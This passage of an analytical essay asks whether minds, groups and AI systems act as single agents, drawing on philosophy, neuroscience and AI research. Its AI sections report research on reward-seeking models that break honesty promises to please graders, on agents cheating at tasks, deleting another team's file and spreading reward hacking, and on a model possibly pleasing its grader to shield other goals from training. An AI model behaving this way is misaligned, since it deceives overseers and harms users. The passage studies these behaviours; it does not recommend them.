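Ngo replies that it ends with subagents so simple that planning hardly matters. One might exist only to pick up a cup, with a utility of 1 if it succeeds within a second, 0 if it doesn't, and −10 if it knocks the cup over. He thinks coalitions matter most for agents that must form new concepts. One part of such an agent may devise a clever plan that another part can't criticise in the same terms but can still reject because similar plans have failed before. A chess program that calculates far enough ahead doesn't need warnings based on past failures, but Ngo expects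 even AI systems far more capable than people to need them in the real world.

This reply narrows the theory to a more plausible claim, but the claim is still hard to test. An undivided agent could consult other agents and do whatever their coalition would choose, so it could behave just like an agent made of subagents. The mathematics has a similar problem. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution *P* that gives every outcome some probability is a logarithmic pool of as many different members as one likes. For two equally weighted members, one can choose almost any distribution *Q* for the first and rescale *P*²/*Q* to get the second. So the fact that a system can be divided into subagents this way is no evidence that it contains them.

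Requiring every member to gain rules out some pools. For example, no member can gain from a pool that makes every outcome equally likely. But this requirement doesn't identify the real subagents in the pools that remain. To identify them, researchers would still have to change one part of the system and see whether it finds another way to pursue its goal.

A rival account, based on selection, makes more specific predictions. Ants in a colony cooperate because they survive or die together, and a company can plan ten years ahead if no competitor can bankrupt it before then. But the account doesn't explain how millions of unrelated people can build a country together.

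Ngo agrees that coalitional agency needs much more mathematical structure before it is a useful theory. He proposes working out which procedures subagents would choose under which conditions. The weekend example suggests that subagents may tend to merge if they can inspect one another's values, and to keep votes or auctions if they can hide them. Researchers could test this by training groups of learners that differ only in whether members can see one another's rewards.

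## Do trained AI systems act as one agent?

Developers train a language model, which is a large neural network, to predict text, then train it further by rewarding good answers. Any goals the model has come from this training, and developers don't usually choose them one by one. Some people expect enough training to fuse a system's parts into a single coherent agent, while others expect specialised parts to stay separate however long training lasts.

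### Fusion or specialisation

In an online discussion with Sotala, one reader accepted that a powerful AI would probably start out with many subagents, but thought training might make them cohere, perhaps because the subagent with the most stable goals would win. Sotala agreed that a mind could get rid of outright contradictions between its parts, but doubted that any practical mind would stop having subagents. Designing tiny machines and reasoning about other people need different skills, which separate systems can handle more efficiently than a combined one. A brain also stores its memories in many places, which have to take turns sending information through a few narrow connections.

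Suppose ten memory systems hold evidence about a decision, and each needs one second to send its evidence to a central process. If they send it one at a time, collecting it all takes ten seconds. If the systems instead spent one second weighing their own evidence in parallel, then sent their verdicts in turn at a tenth of a second each, the decision would take two seconds.

The reader replied with the example of a person using AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts protein shapes. The program does specialised work, but only the person has goals. An AI might similarly have one central planner that hands out tasks too small to need long-term planning. The reader conceded that this AI might be less capable than one with more independent parts, but thought it might pursue its goal more consistently.

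Limited bandwidth is a reason to have separate subsystems, but it isn't by itself a reason to have separate subagents, because all ten memory systems could serve the same goal.

Sotala also thinks the outcome depends on the training. An AI trained for one goal may have no reason to be inconsistent, while one that must give everybody an acceptable answer may have almost as much reason to be inconsistent as people do. He thinks that if the parts of such a system can't influence how it sets its priorities, a part focused on some useless detail may stay in control, but if they can, each part has an incentive to seize that process. He still expects that, after enough trial and error, somebody will build an AI far more unified than any human.

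Another reader pointed out that a language model first learns to imitate a huge range of writers, and later training only partly narrows this range. Lee and colleagues start from the same idea in their theorem about Luigi and Waluigi.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

If training fuses a model's goals, its choices should fit a single utility function. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested whether language models' preferences between states of the world fit one. It looked for cycles like the one in the three sailors' majority votes. The chance of finding a cycle fell sharply as models got larger, and was below 1 per cent for the largest. A utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

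A model that chose at random would do much worse. Its three pairwise choices among three outcomes could come out in eight equally likely ways, two of which are cycles, so it would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. But a committee of three subagents with unrelated rankings, settling each choice by majority vote, would produce a cycle only about 5.6 per cent of the time, and less often if their rankings were similar. If the subagents instead added up their utilities with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, they would never produce one.

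The result is therefore good evidence that larger models have more consistent preferences, but weak evidence that each has only one goal. It also concerns only how models rank outcomes, and a model that ranks them consistently could still lose track of its goal during a long task.

### Consistent mistakes and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail. A model that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same mistake, while a model that is a "hot mess" should make different ones. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

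error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The team's main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, and measure squared distances between them:

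| How often the model gives each answer | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| B, C and D a third each | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic measure of distance, but got similar results with squared distances.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But even among attempts at the same task, the longer ones were much more incoherent, though about as successful.

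As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest questions became somewhat more random, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

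A larger model can be more incoherent in this sense and yet more reliable. If bias² falls from 0.40 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.40 to 0.15, total error falls from 0.80 to 0.20, but error-incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

Averaging several answers also helps, because it divides the variance by the number of answers without changing the bias. For the second model in the table, averaging eight answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and error-incoherence from 60 to 16 per cent. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

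Error-incoherence doesn't measure how many goals a model has. The model that answers A half the time and B half the time might be one agent with noisy judgement, or it might contain two subagents that take turns. The model in the last row might have a single goal, to give any wrong answer. It would then have an error-incoherence of 33 per cent even though it achieved its goal every time.

The tasks also had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could become the main source of error in more capable models. All the language models they tested date from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

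### Conflict within a single run

A model can represent two competing answers at once. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) caused this in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* by telling models something false, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asking what the capital is. They call the model's internal representation of each possible answer a "belief", whether or not the model treats it as true.

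To measure how active a belief was, they took the model's internal state at one point in its reasoning and inserted it into a separate run, where it replaced the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to mention Paris, they counted the Paris belief as present at that point. A belief's dominance is the share of the points tested at which it is present. If two beliefs have dominance φ₁ and φ₂ at some position in the text, the conflict there is

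φ₁φ₂(1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|).

Two beliefs that each have a dominance of 0.6 give a conflict of 0.36. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, the conflict is only 0.018.

The beliefs do influence the answer. When the team strengthened the belief a model hadn't acted on, the balance between the two answers shifted towards the answer that fit it in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure varied with the model, the task and the belief.

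The team also told one model, Llama 3.3, whether to trust the user's claim or its own knowledge when the two conflicted. When told to trust the user, Llama gave the false answer in 39 per cent of the cases with the least internal conflict and 53 per cent of those with the most. When it was told to trust its own knowledge, the figures were 11 and 7 per cent. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues suggest that the model may detect conflict and then follow the instruction more closely.

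The rise from 39 to 53 per cent has a simpler explanation. Llama tends to favour the true answer, so a high conflict score may just mean that the false answer has become more active. This doesn't explain why the figure falls under the other instruction, but that fall is small.

Neither belief looks like a subagent. The Paris representation makes the answer "Paris" more likely, but there is no sign that it would find another way to produce that answer if something blocked it. The experiment shows subsystems competing, but a single arbitration process could settle that competition in service of one goal.

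Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, sometimes point out a conflict and then carry on without resolving it. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) describes an agent that had to reconstruct a diagram of causes and effects in which nothing could cause a variable called U. Its analysis produced two arrows pointing into U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the rule, then reversed the arrows without investigating why its analysis had broken the rule, and it failed the task.

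The team had another language model read 44 runs by one agent and flag those that showed this pattern. Of the 16 flagged runs, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the other 28. For a second agent, 9 of the 12 flagged runs failed, compared with 17 of the other 31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting words such as "however" and "wait" predicted failure nearly as well for the first agent, since 14 of the 16 runs with the most such words failed. Hard tasks probably produce both more conflicts and more failures, so the pattern may not cause the failures it predicts.

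Unlike Howard's robot, which kept switching between two routes, the agent with the diagram chose one course and kept to it. There are at least two explanations. It may have wanted only to satisfy the rule about U, in which case reversing the arrows served that goal well. Or it may have wanted a correct diagram but not known how to get one. Researchers could test which is right by giving the agent an easy way to find out what had gone wrong. It would use this if it wanted a correct diagram, but would have no reason to if it wanted only to satisfy the rule.

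### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to seek high scores from its grader, the process that scores its answers. Such a model can behave exactly like one that aims to do what its developers intend, because graders usually reward what developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They trained models to believe that the grader rewarded one thing and that users or developers wanted another.

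The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that didn't include safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so a model couldn't simply imitate behaviour it had read about. The team also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise the test and act on what it thought the testers wanted.

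The documents had to describe a preference for both the grader and the users. If they had described only the grader's, a model that wanted to help users might have inferred that users shared it. In an early trial, a model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted that style.

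Let *R*₁ be how often a model does something when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it, and *R*₂ how often it does the same thing when their preferences are reversed. The team's score is the difference between the log-odds:

Δ = ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)].

A positive score means that the model sides with the grader.

In one test, a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor that it would be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9 per cent when they said that it rewarded honesty, which gives a score of about 4.2. An earlier version broke the promise 40 and 24 per cent of the time, for a score of about 0.7.

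The team found a similar trend in 14 coding tests, where on average the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their responses to conflicts between other parties changed little. To check their method, the team also tested models that they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

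*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in length or variety, but nobody has tested whether this explains the different results.

It is harder to say whether the late version of o3 had one goal or several. A model whose only goal was the grader's approval should have broken its promise nearly always in one condition and almost never in the other. O3 broke it 87 and 9 per cent of the time, which is close to this pattern, and the remainder could come from a weaker goal of honesty or from random variation. The experiment shows that the grader's preference usually prevailed, but not whether honesty was a goal at all. Researchers could test for this by varying how strongly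 the grader prefers a completed task. If the model broke its promise gradually more often as this preference grew, honesty would probably be a competing goal.

A model might also please the grader to prevent further training from changing some other goal, as Højmark and colleagues point out. A system with several goals could then look unified during training, because the same behaviour would serve all of them. Similarly, a mouse's hunger and thirst circuits both benefit if it escapes from an owl, but they conflict again once it is safe. The parts of such an AI might also come into conflict once no grader could affect them.

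### Why varied training might favour one strategy

Reward-seeking has an advantage over narrower habits because it is useful in every kind of task. Suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task either through a habit that works only on that kind or by working out what the grader will reward. Suppose also that each training task makes every strategy that works on it 1 per cent stronger, and that the habits start 10,000 times as strong as reward-seeking.

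If all 2,000 training tasks are of one kind, the habit and reward-seeking grow equally, and the habit stays 10,000 times as strong as reward-seeking. If there are two kinds, with 1,000 tasks each, training strengthens each habit on 1,000 tasks but strengthens reward-seeking on all 2,000. Reward-seeking's strength relative to each habit then rises by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so it ends up about twice as strong as either habit. Real training mostly strengthens strategies that the model has tried, so a very rare strategy would spread more slowly than in this example.

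*Physics of RL*, an online post, reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues developed a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. They tested it on different models and training set-ups, and argue that such measurements give researchers a common way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

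The best argument for expecting training to unify a model is that varied training seems to favor reward-seeking, but the unifying goal may not be the one its developers intended. The argument also applies to any useful general strategy, including working out what the user wants. Reward-seeking has an advantage over that strategy only where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

### What cheating rates reveal

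In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the results of tests in which AI agents could cheat at ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios: 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

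Cheating and reward-seeking are different, as Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game exploited its reward by going round in circles to earn a high score, though it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might consider faking a test result but do the work properly because it decides a grader would probably notice. A model that rarely cheats may therefore still have an unintended goal, and frequent cheating doesn't show that a model seeks reward.

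An average cheating rate also doesn't show whether the cheating is consistent. A model would have a rate of 8 per cent if it always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it had an 8 per cent chance of cheating in each. If cheating counts as 1 and not cheating as 0, the first model has an error-incoherence of zero by Hägele and colleagues' measure. The second has a bias² of 0.08² = 0.0064 and a variance of 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, so its error-incoherence is 92 per cent. The first model seems to follow a rule, perhaps in pursuit of one unintended goal. The second might have two goals of varying strength, or have one goal and pursue it unreliably.

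Even an agent that cheats consistently may not have conflicting goals. The agent that deleted the file may have had only the goal of freeing up space. It would have had a second goal only if it also tended to protect other people's work when it could, for example by deleting an unused file of the same size instead.

### Teams with opposed roles

Engineers also build systems from several language models and deliberately give the models opposed roles. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes one that analyses financial data. A planner decides what to do and what would count as success, other agents write and run the code, and critics check the results. Any critic can reject work and send it back for another attempt. The writers and critics run on models from different companies, so they are less likely to share blind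 spots.

The researchers, who work for the company that built the system, studied 522 sessions with real users. The critics accepted the first attempt in 130 sessions and asked for changes in the other 392. Users eventually rejected the result in 41 sessions. From these counts, the researchers report a success rate of 92.1 per cent and say the critics reduced the error rate from 75 to 7.9 per cent.

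The 75 per cent error rate is the share of sessions in which a critic objected, and the 7.9 per cent rate is the share in which a user did. The researchers couldn't measure how often critics rejected good work, so the true error rate of the first attempts may have been lower than 75 per cent. Users may also have accepted results that contained mistakes.

A direct comparison is more informative but very small. On one task, matching invoices to recorded expenses, the team was right in 18 of 20 trials and a single model in 6 of 10. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 14 per cent of the time. Asking the single model to check its own work didn't help. In three of five trials where it had found the right answer, it changed to a wrong one.

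The critics may have helped because they checked the work separately, whether or not their goals conflicted with anyone else's. They never disagreed with one another in these sessions, because each judged a different aspect of the work. Giving the critics the same instructions as the writers, but still having them review the work separately, would show how much the opposed roles contribute. It is also unclear whether separation or conflicting goals helped the four networks that Dulberg and colleagues trained.

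Separate agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which could see their teammates' work. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

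The financial team's design may limit this kind of spread, because the agents that manage the work see only the approved version, not the failed attempts. But copying alone wouldn't make a team one agent, because 256 agents that each cheat on their own task behave alike without working towards a common outcome.

The financial team comes closer to acting as one agent. It works towards a result that meets the planner's criteria, and tries another way when a critic blocks the first, so treating it as one agent helps predict what it will do. Like John and David with their pizza, its members can veto a result without sharing all their goals. But the team can't settle every conflict itself. If its critics reject a piece of work for contradictory reasons, the system is designed to ask a person to decide.

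## Can a system of conflicting parts have a single point of view?

A firm, a bee colony or a team of AI programs can behave like one agent, but that doesn't show that it has a point of view. A system has a single point of view in the rational sense if it weighs all its reasons together, in the access sense if what any part detects can guide the rest, and in the experiential sense if a single subject has all the experiences that occur in it.

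### Weighing reasons together

The philosopher Carol Rovane argues that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to work out what would be best, all things considered, and to act on the answer. In her view, the things to consider are the beliefs and values that bear on some shared project, and neither a body nor a stream of consciousness determines in advance which beliefs and values belong together.

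Suppose a university department has to choose its degree requirements. If the members only vote, the only reason the department can give a student for a compulsory course is that it won the vote. If they pool their relevant thoughts and work out what follows from all of them, the department has reasons of its own, and Rovane counts it as one agent spread over several people. A lecturer's thoughts about the degree then belong to the department, while the lecturer's other thoughts may belong to an agent slightly smaller than a human being. Rovane sees nothing irrational in this division, because good reasoning can go on within each set of thoughts.

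By this standard, a hungry and thirsty mouse probably has no rational point of view. Its brain selects an action, but nothing suggests that the mouse judges which action would be best and holds itself to that judgement.

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that having one body forces you to act as one person. She imagines that the two halves of your brain disagree and send contradictory orders to your limbs. Neither half can achieve anything until they agree. Korsgaard adds that people who deliberate think of themselves as choosing between their desires, rather than waiting to see which one wins, so they need a principle of choice that they regard as their own. Careers and friendships extend this unity over time, because they depend on what the same person does years later.

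In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) contrasts two pictures of the mind. In the "Combat Model", which she finds in Hume, reason and passion fight for control. In the "Constitutional Model", which she finds in Plato and Kant, reason and passion have different jobs, and an action comes from the whole person the way a law comes from a state.

Having one body gives people a strong practical reason to unify their lives, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, so the argument from the body proves less than Korsgaard wants. A mouse also has only one body, and it manages with arbitration. Rovane similarly objects that coordinated movement doesn't require rational unity. One body can also serve several agents in turn, as when the lecturer marks essays by the department's rules at ten and plans a family holiday at eleven. Korsgaard accepts that groups can be agents,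 and that human bodies might not be the basic units of agency if technology were different.

### The test of weak will

Weakness of will is a problem for anyone who thinks that acting requires unity. *multiplicity self narrative and akrasia* (2014) describes two seemingly incompatible claims that many philosophers want to accept. One is that people sometimes act against what they think they have most reason to do. The other is that every action rests on a judgement about what one has most reason to do.

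Korsgaard holds that acting means unifying oneself under a principle, which makes it hard to see how anyone could act against their principles. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (Garnett, 2011) explains her answer by comparing actions to houses. A house has to provide shelter, but a house with a leaking roof is still a house, only a bad one. Likewise, an irrational action can be defective and still be an action.

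Garnett doubts that Korsgaard can give this answer. Her main argument seems to leave no room for degrees, since it says a person either identifies with a general principle or is a mere heap of impulses. He also uses an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that she should give up her child for adoption but can't bring herself to sign the papers. She acts on a desire to keep this particular child and has no general principle in mind, yet the decision expresses her character deeply. It seems wrong to say that she isn't acting.

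Rovane's account handles the case better because it requires an agent to be committed to unity but not to achieve it. If the mother criticises herself for failing to sign, she is one agent who fell short of her own standard. If she doesn't, she may have changed her mind.

A third possibility is that she contains two agents. Both claims in the puzzle could then be true, because one agent would judge that signing was best while the other judged that keeping the child was best and acted on that. But without independent evidence of the second agent, this explanation could be made to fit any lapse, as could Sotala's unconvinced subagents. If she regrets the lapse and tries to prevent another, that is some evidence that she is only one agent.

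*Akrasia, collective and individual* defines akrasia, or weakness of will, as failing to act as required when conditions are favourable and nothing has malfunctioned. A patient whose left hand undoes the work of the right is not weak-willed by this definition, because something has malfunctioned.

### A view that no member holds

A group that tries to reason as one faces a difficulty that doesn't depend on anybody's weakness. Suppose the three sailors agree to sail today if, and only if, the weather is good and the boat is sound:

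| | Is the weather good? | Is the boat sound? | Should we sail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each sailor is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for sailing and still refuses to sail. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, because the group has to choose between following the majority on every question and being consistent.

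This problem is not limited to majority voting. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that no rule for combining members' judgements can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements that includes everything it implies, if the rule must work for whatever consistent judgements each member holds and treat all members alike and all propositions alike.

For three members, the sailors' votes are enough to prove it. The statements "the weather is good", "the boat is sound" and "these are not both true" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group must accept the opposite of the last one, that the weather is good and the boat is sound. But this implies the other two statements, which the group has just rejected.

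A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. For example, majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group ends up with that person's consistent views. The three sailors can't line up this way, because anyone who is alone in a view has to stand at one of the two ends. Carla is alone in her view of the weather, Ben in his view of the boat, and Anna in wanting to sail.

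The sailors could also let one person decide, or vote only on the two conditions and accept the conclusion that follows. They would sail under the second plan, even though two of the three think they shouldn't.

A group that votes separately on three conditions can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) imagines three workers who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose giving up the rise. But two workers accept each condition, so a company that reasons from its majority views will give it up.

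Groups can't avoid the problem by taking one question at a time. In another of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. By September, these decisions affect whether it should cut other spending, and another majority vote may contradict them. Pettit concludes that groups that keep their judgements consistent have minds of their own, though he doesn't think they are conscious.

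Such groups can presumably be weak-willed. The company might decide on the sacrifice and then fail to make it, because everyone who has to carry out the decision thinks it is wrong.

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, denies that these results show group agency to be irreducible to individual agency. The sailors' case supports some caution about irreducibility, because anyone who knows their rule and how they voted on the weather and the boat can work out that they will sail. The group's view on sailing differs from that of most members, but it still depends entirely on what they think about the weather and the boat. That is enough for a separate rational point of view in Rovane's sense, and it doesn't require anything besides the sailors.

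### Sharing information

Reasons can be weighed together only if they are part of the same deliberation. If Carla sees a rock and tells nobody, her knowledge of it can't affect how Anna steers.

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes how a brain might share information. Many specialised processes run at once without awareness and compete for a limited workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winning content to the other processes, so that memory, speech and planning can use it. In a later version, the global neuronal workspace theory, the broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity called ignition, in which the prefrontal cortex has a large role.

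Some evidence fits well with the idea that a content either enters the workspace or doesn't. When two targets appear close together in a rapid stream of images, people often miss the second. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) notes that people tend either to see it or to miss it, with little in between. Late brain responses also change sharply at the point where a partly hidden image becomes visible.

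Other findings count against the workspace theory. The Cogitate consortium tested it on 256 people, using predictions its supporters had agreed on in advance. The theory predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. The sites that responded strongly when the picture appeared didn't ignite when it disappeared, although other parts of the brain did respond. One of the main predictions of integrated information theory, the rival in the same test, also failed. Supporters of the workspace theory interpret the results differently. The missing ignition is stronger evidence against the proposed role of the prefrontal cortex than against the general idea of a broadcast.

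A broadcast wouldn't settle a conflict by itself, because it gives the parts shared information but not a shared goal. Hunger and thirst could both receive the information that water is on the left and food is on the right, and still push an animal in opposite directions.

### Is consciousness for settling conflicts?

The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella links consciousness to conflict more directly. In his supramodular interaction theory, conscious states let separate response systems influence one another when they compete for the skeletal muscles. *The olfactory system as the gateway to the neural correlates of consciousness* applies this to "integrated actions", in which two plans, each active enough to drive behaviour alone, compete for the same muscles. Someone carrying a hot dish, for example, feels the urge to drop it while holding on.

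The theory predicts that conflicts elsewhere in the body will go unnoticed. Bright light makes the pupil shrink and excitement makes it widen, but nobody feels torn between the two. In laboratory studies that Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige review, people with incompatible intentions to move reported stronger feelings than people with compatible ones. Conflicts involving smooth muscle, which people don't control voluntarily, didn't produce the same pattern. Without this comparison, the results would show only that conflict in general is noticeable.

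But the brain can settle many conflicts over movement without a clear need for consciousness. The gates in the basal ganglia release one action and hold back competing ones whether or not the animal is aware of the conflict. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed in 1998 that people can have a conflict over movement without seeing what caused it. They flashed a number too briefly for people to notice, then showed a visible number that people had to classify as larger or smaller than five by pressing a button with one hand or the other. People began to prepare a response to the hidden number, and they answered more slowly when that response used the wrong hand.

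Morsella could reply that the hidden number's plan was too weak to drive behaviour on its own, so this wasn't an integrated action. That reading of the definition is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers can measure each plan's strength separately. People may also feel conflicts involving skeletal muscles more because they have more sensation from those muscles, or because such conflicts last longer. A decisive test would use conflicts confined to involuntary processes, but Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that researchers still have no reliable way to measure people's awareness of their inner body without asking them.

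Even if Morsella is right about when conflicts become conscious, his theory doesn't explain why settling them should feel like anything. *Adaptive Skeletal Muscle Action Requires Anticipation and “Conscious Broadcasting”* acknowledges this limitation.

### One experience or two in a divided brain?

Researchers have a rare chance to study experience in a divided system when surgeons cut a patient's corpus callosum, the main link between the brain's hemispheres. Bekir and colleagues recall a classic demonstration in which the word "hot" appears on the left of a patient's view and reaches the right hemisphere, while "dog" appears on the right and reaches the left hemisphere, which controls speech. The patient says "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand, and never reports a hot dog.

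In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the interpretation that the operation creates two conscious subjects, one for each hemisphere. They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Both could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and roughly where, whether they answered in words, with the left hand or with the right. This held even when they were highly confident, which suggests that they weren't guessing. But they couldn't compare two pictures on opposite sides of their view. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception but left each of them a single conscious subject.

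Critics, including Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga, objected that one hemisphere may have passed information to the other indirectly. A slight movement of the eyes or head can act as a signal between them, and each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side. Such cues could more easily reveal that something had appeared than what it was. Two subjects cooperating in this way could have produced the same answers.

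The same doubt applies in the other direction. A patient's inability to combine two words shows that certain information didn't reach certain responses. This is a failure of access, and a single subject could have experiences that it can't fully combine or report.

The brain's hemispheres can share several kinds of information through a small part of the corpus callosum. In a recent study by Bekir and colleagues, the man with about a centimetre of it left made no mistakes in the touch test and also passed tests of language and of arranging patterned blocks. The researchers had expected his hemispheres to share only visual information, because the remaining fibres, at the rear, mainly join visual areas. The three patients with complete cuts showed disconnection, although smaller links between their hemispheres were intact. Earlier studies of patients with only these rear fibres had given mixed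 results, perhaps because some tested people within six months of surgery.

A complete cut doesn't always end coordination either. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes a patient who, four decades after the operation, could still match shapes on opposite sides of the field of view and had some networks that spanned both hemispheres. The most likely explanation is that routes deeper in the brain kept the networks coordinated. Pinto's patients couldn't match shapes this way, so results from one or two people are a poor guide to what a complete cut does in general.

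Bekir and colleagues define "functional unity" as the absence of disconnection in such tests. Their patient is unified by that definition, but the definition concerns behaviour, so meeting it doesn't directly show how many subjects his brain contains.

Korsgaard would deny that there is anything more to find out. On her view, consciousness is a feature of activities such as looking and remembering, and its unity is the ability to coordinate them. Split-brain patients need not feel like two people, and they seem normal outside the laboratory, because they find new ways to coordinate. For example, when one hemisphere turns the head to look at something, the other feels the turn and looks too. Coordination can be evidence of a single subject, but it isn't the same thing, because two dancers can also coordinate by feeling each other's movements, and they don't share an experience.

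There may also be no whole number of subjects. Suppose deep brain structures spread a feeling of anxiety to both hemispheres of a split-brain patient. The patient might then experience the anxiety together with what the left hemisphere sees, and also together with what the right hemisphere sees, without experiencing the two sights together. Some philosophers find such partial unity impossible to imagine, but that is weak evidence against it, since people with intact brains have presumably never experienced it.

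### The arms of the octopus

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and roughly two thirds of them are in its arms. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues disconnected octopus arms from the brain and then stimulated them. The arms reached out almost as they do in an intact animal. So the brain may only have to start a reach, while the arm controls the details.

The arms can also avoid some conflicts without central control. Nir Nesher and colleagues found in 2014 that freshly amputated octopus arms gripped many objects, including a skinned octopus arm, but not octopus skin. Something in the skin apparently stops the suckers from attaching, so the brain doesn't have to track all eight arms to keep them from grabbing one another. Intact octopuses sometimes seized amputated arms, which suggests that the brain can override this effect.

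The brain can also use sight to guide an arm. In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues gave octopuses a transparent maze with food in one of three compartments. The route led out of the water, so the arm couldn't follow a chemical trail. Most of the animals learned to steer an arm to the compartment where they could see the food.

This makes the octopus partly unified in the sense of access, but it doesn't show whether an arm feels anything. An arm that reaches after amputation might have its own simple experience, or it might work as unconsciously as a human gut, which also has its own nerves. To show that an arm even had separate access, researchers would have to find information that the arm used flexibly and the brain couldn't use. The arms' reflexes don't meet that standard.

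### The self as a model

People usually feel like single subjects even though their brains have many parts. One explanation is that the single self is a model the brain makes of itself. Dennett compares the self to a centre of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in the middle, but it helps us predict how the ring will balance. "I" may similarly summarise what a body will do without naming any part of the brain. Attention schema theory, which applies a related idea to awareness, holds that a brain attributes awareness to itself because it has a simplified model of its own attention.

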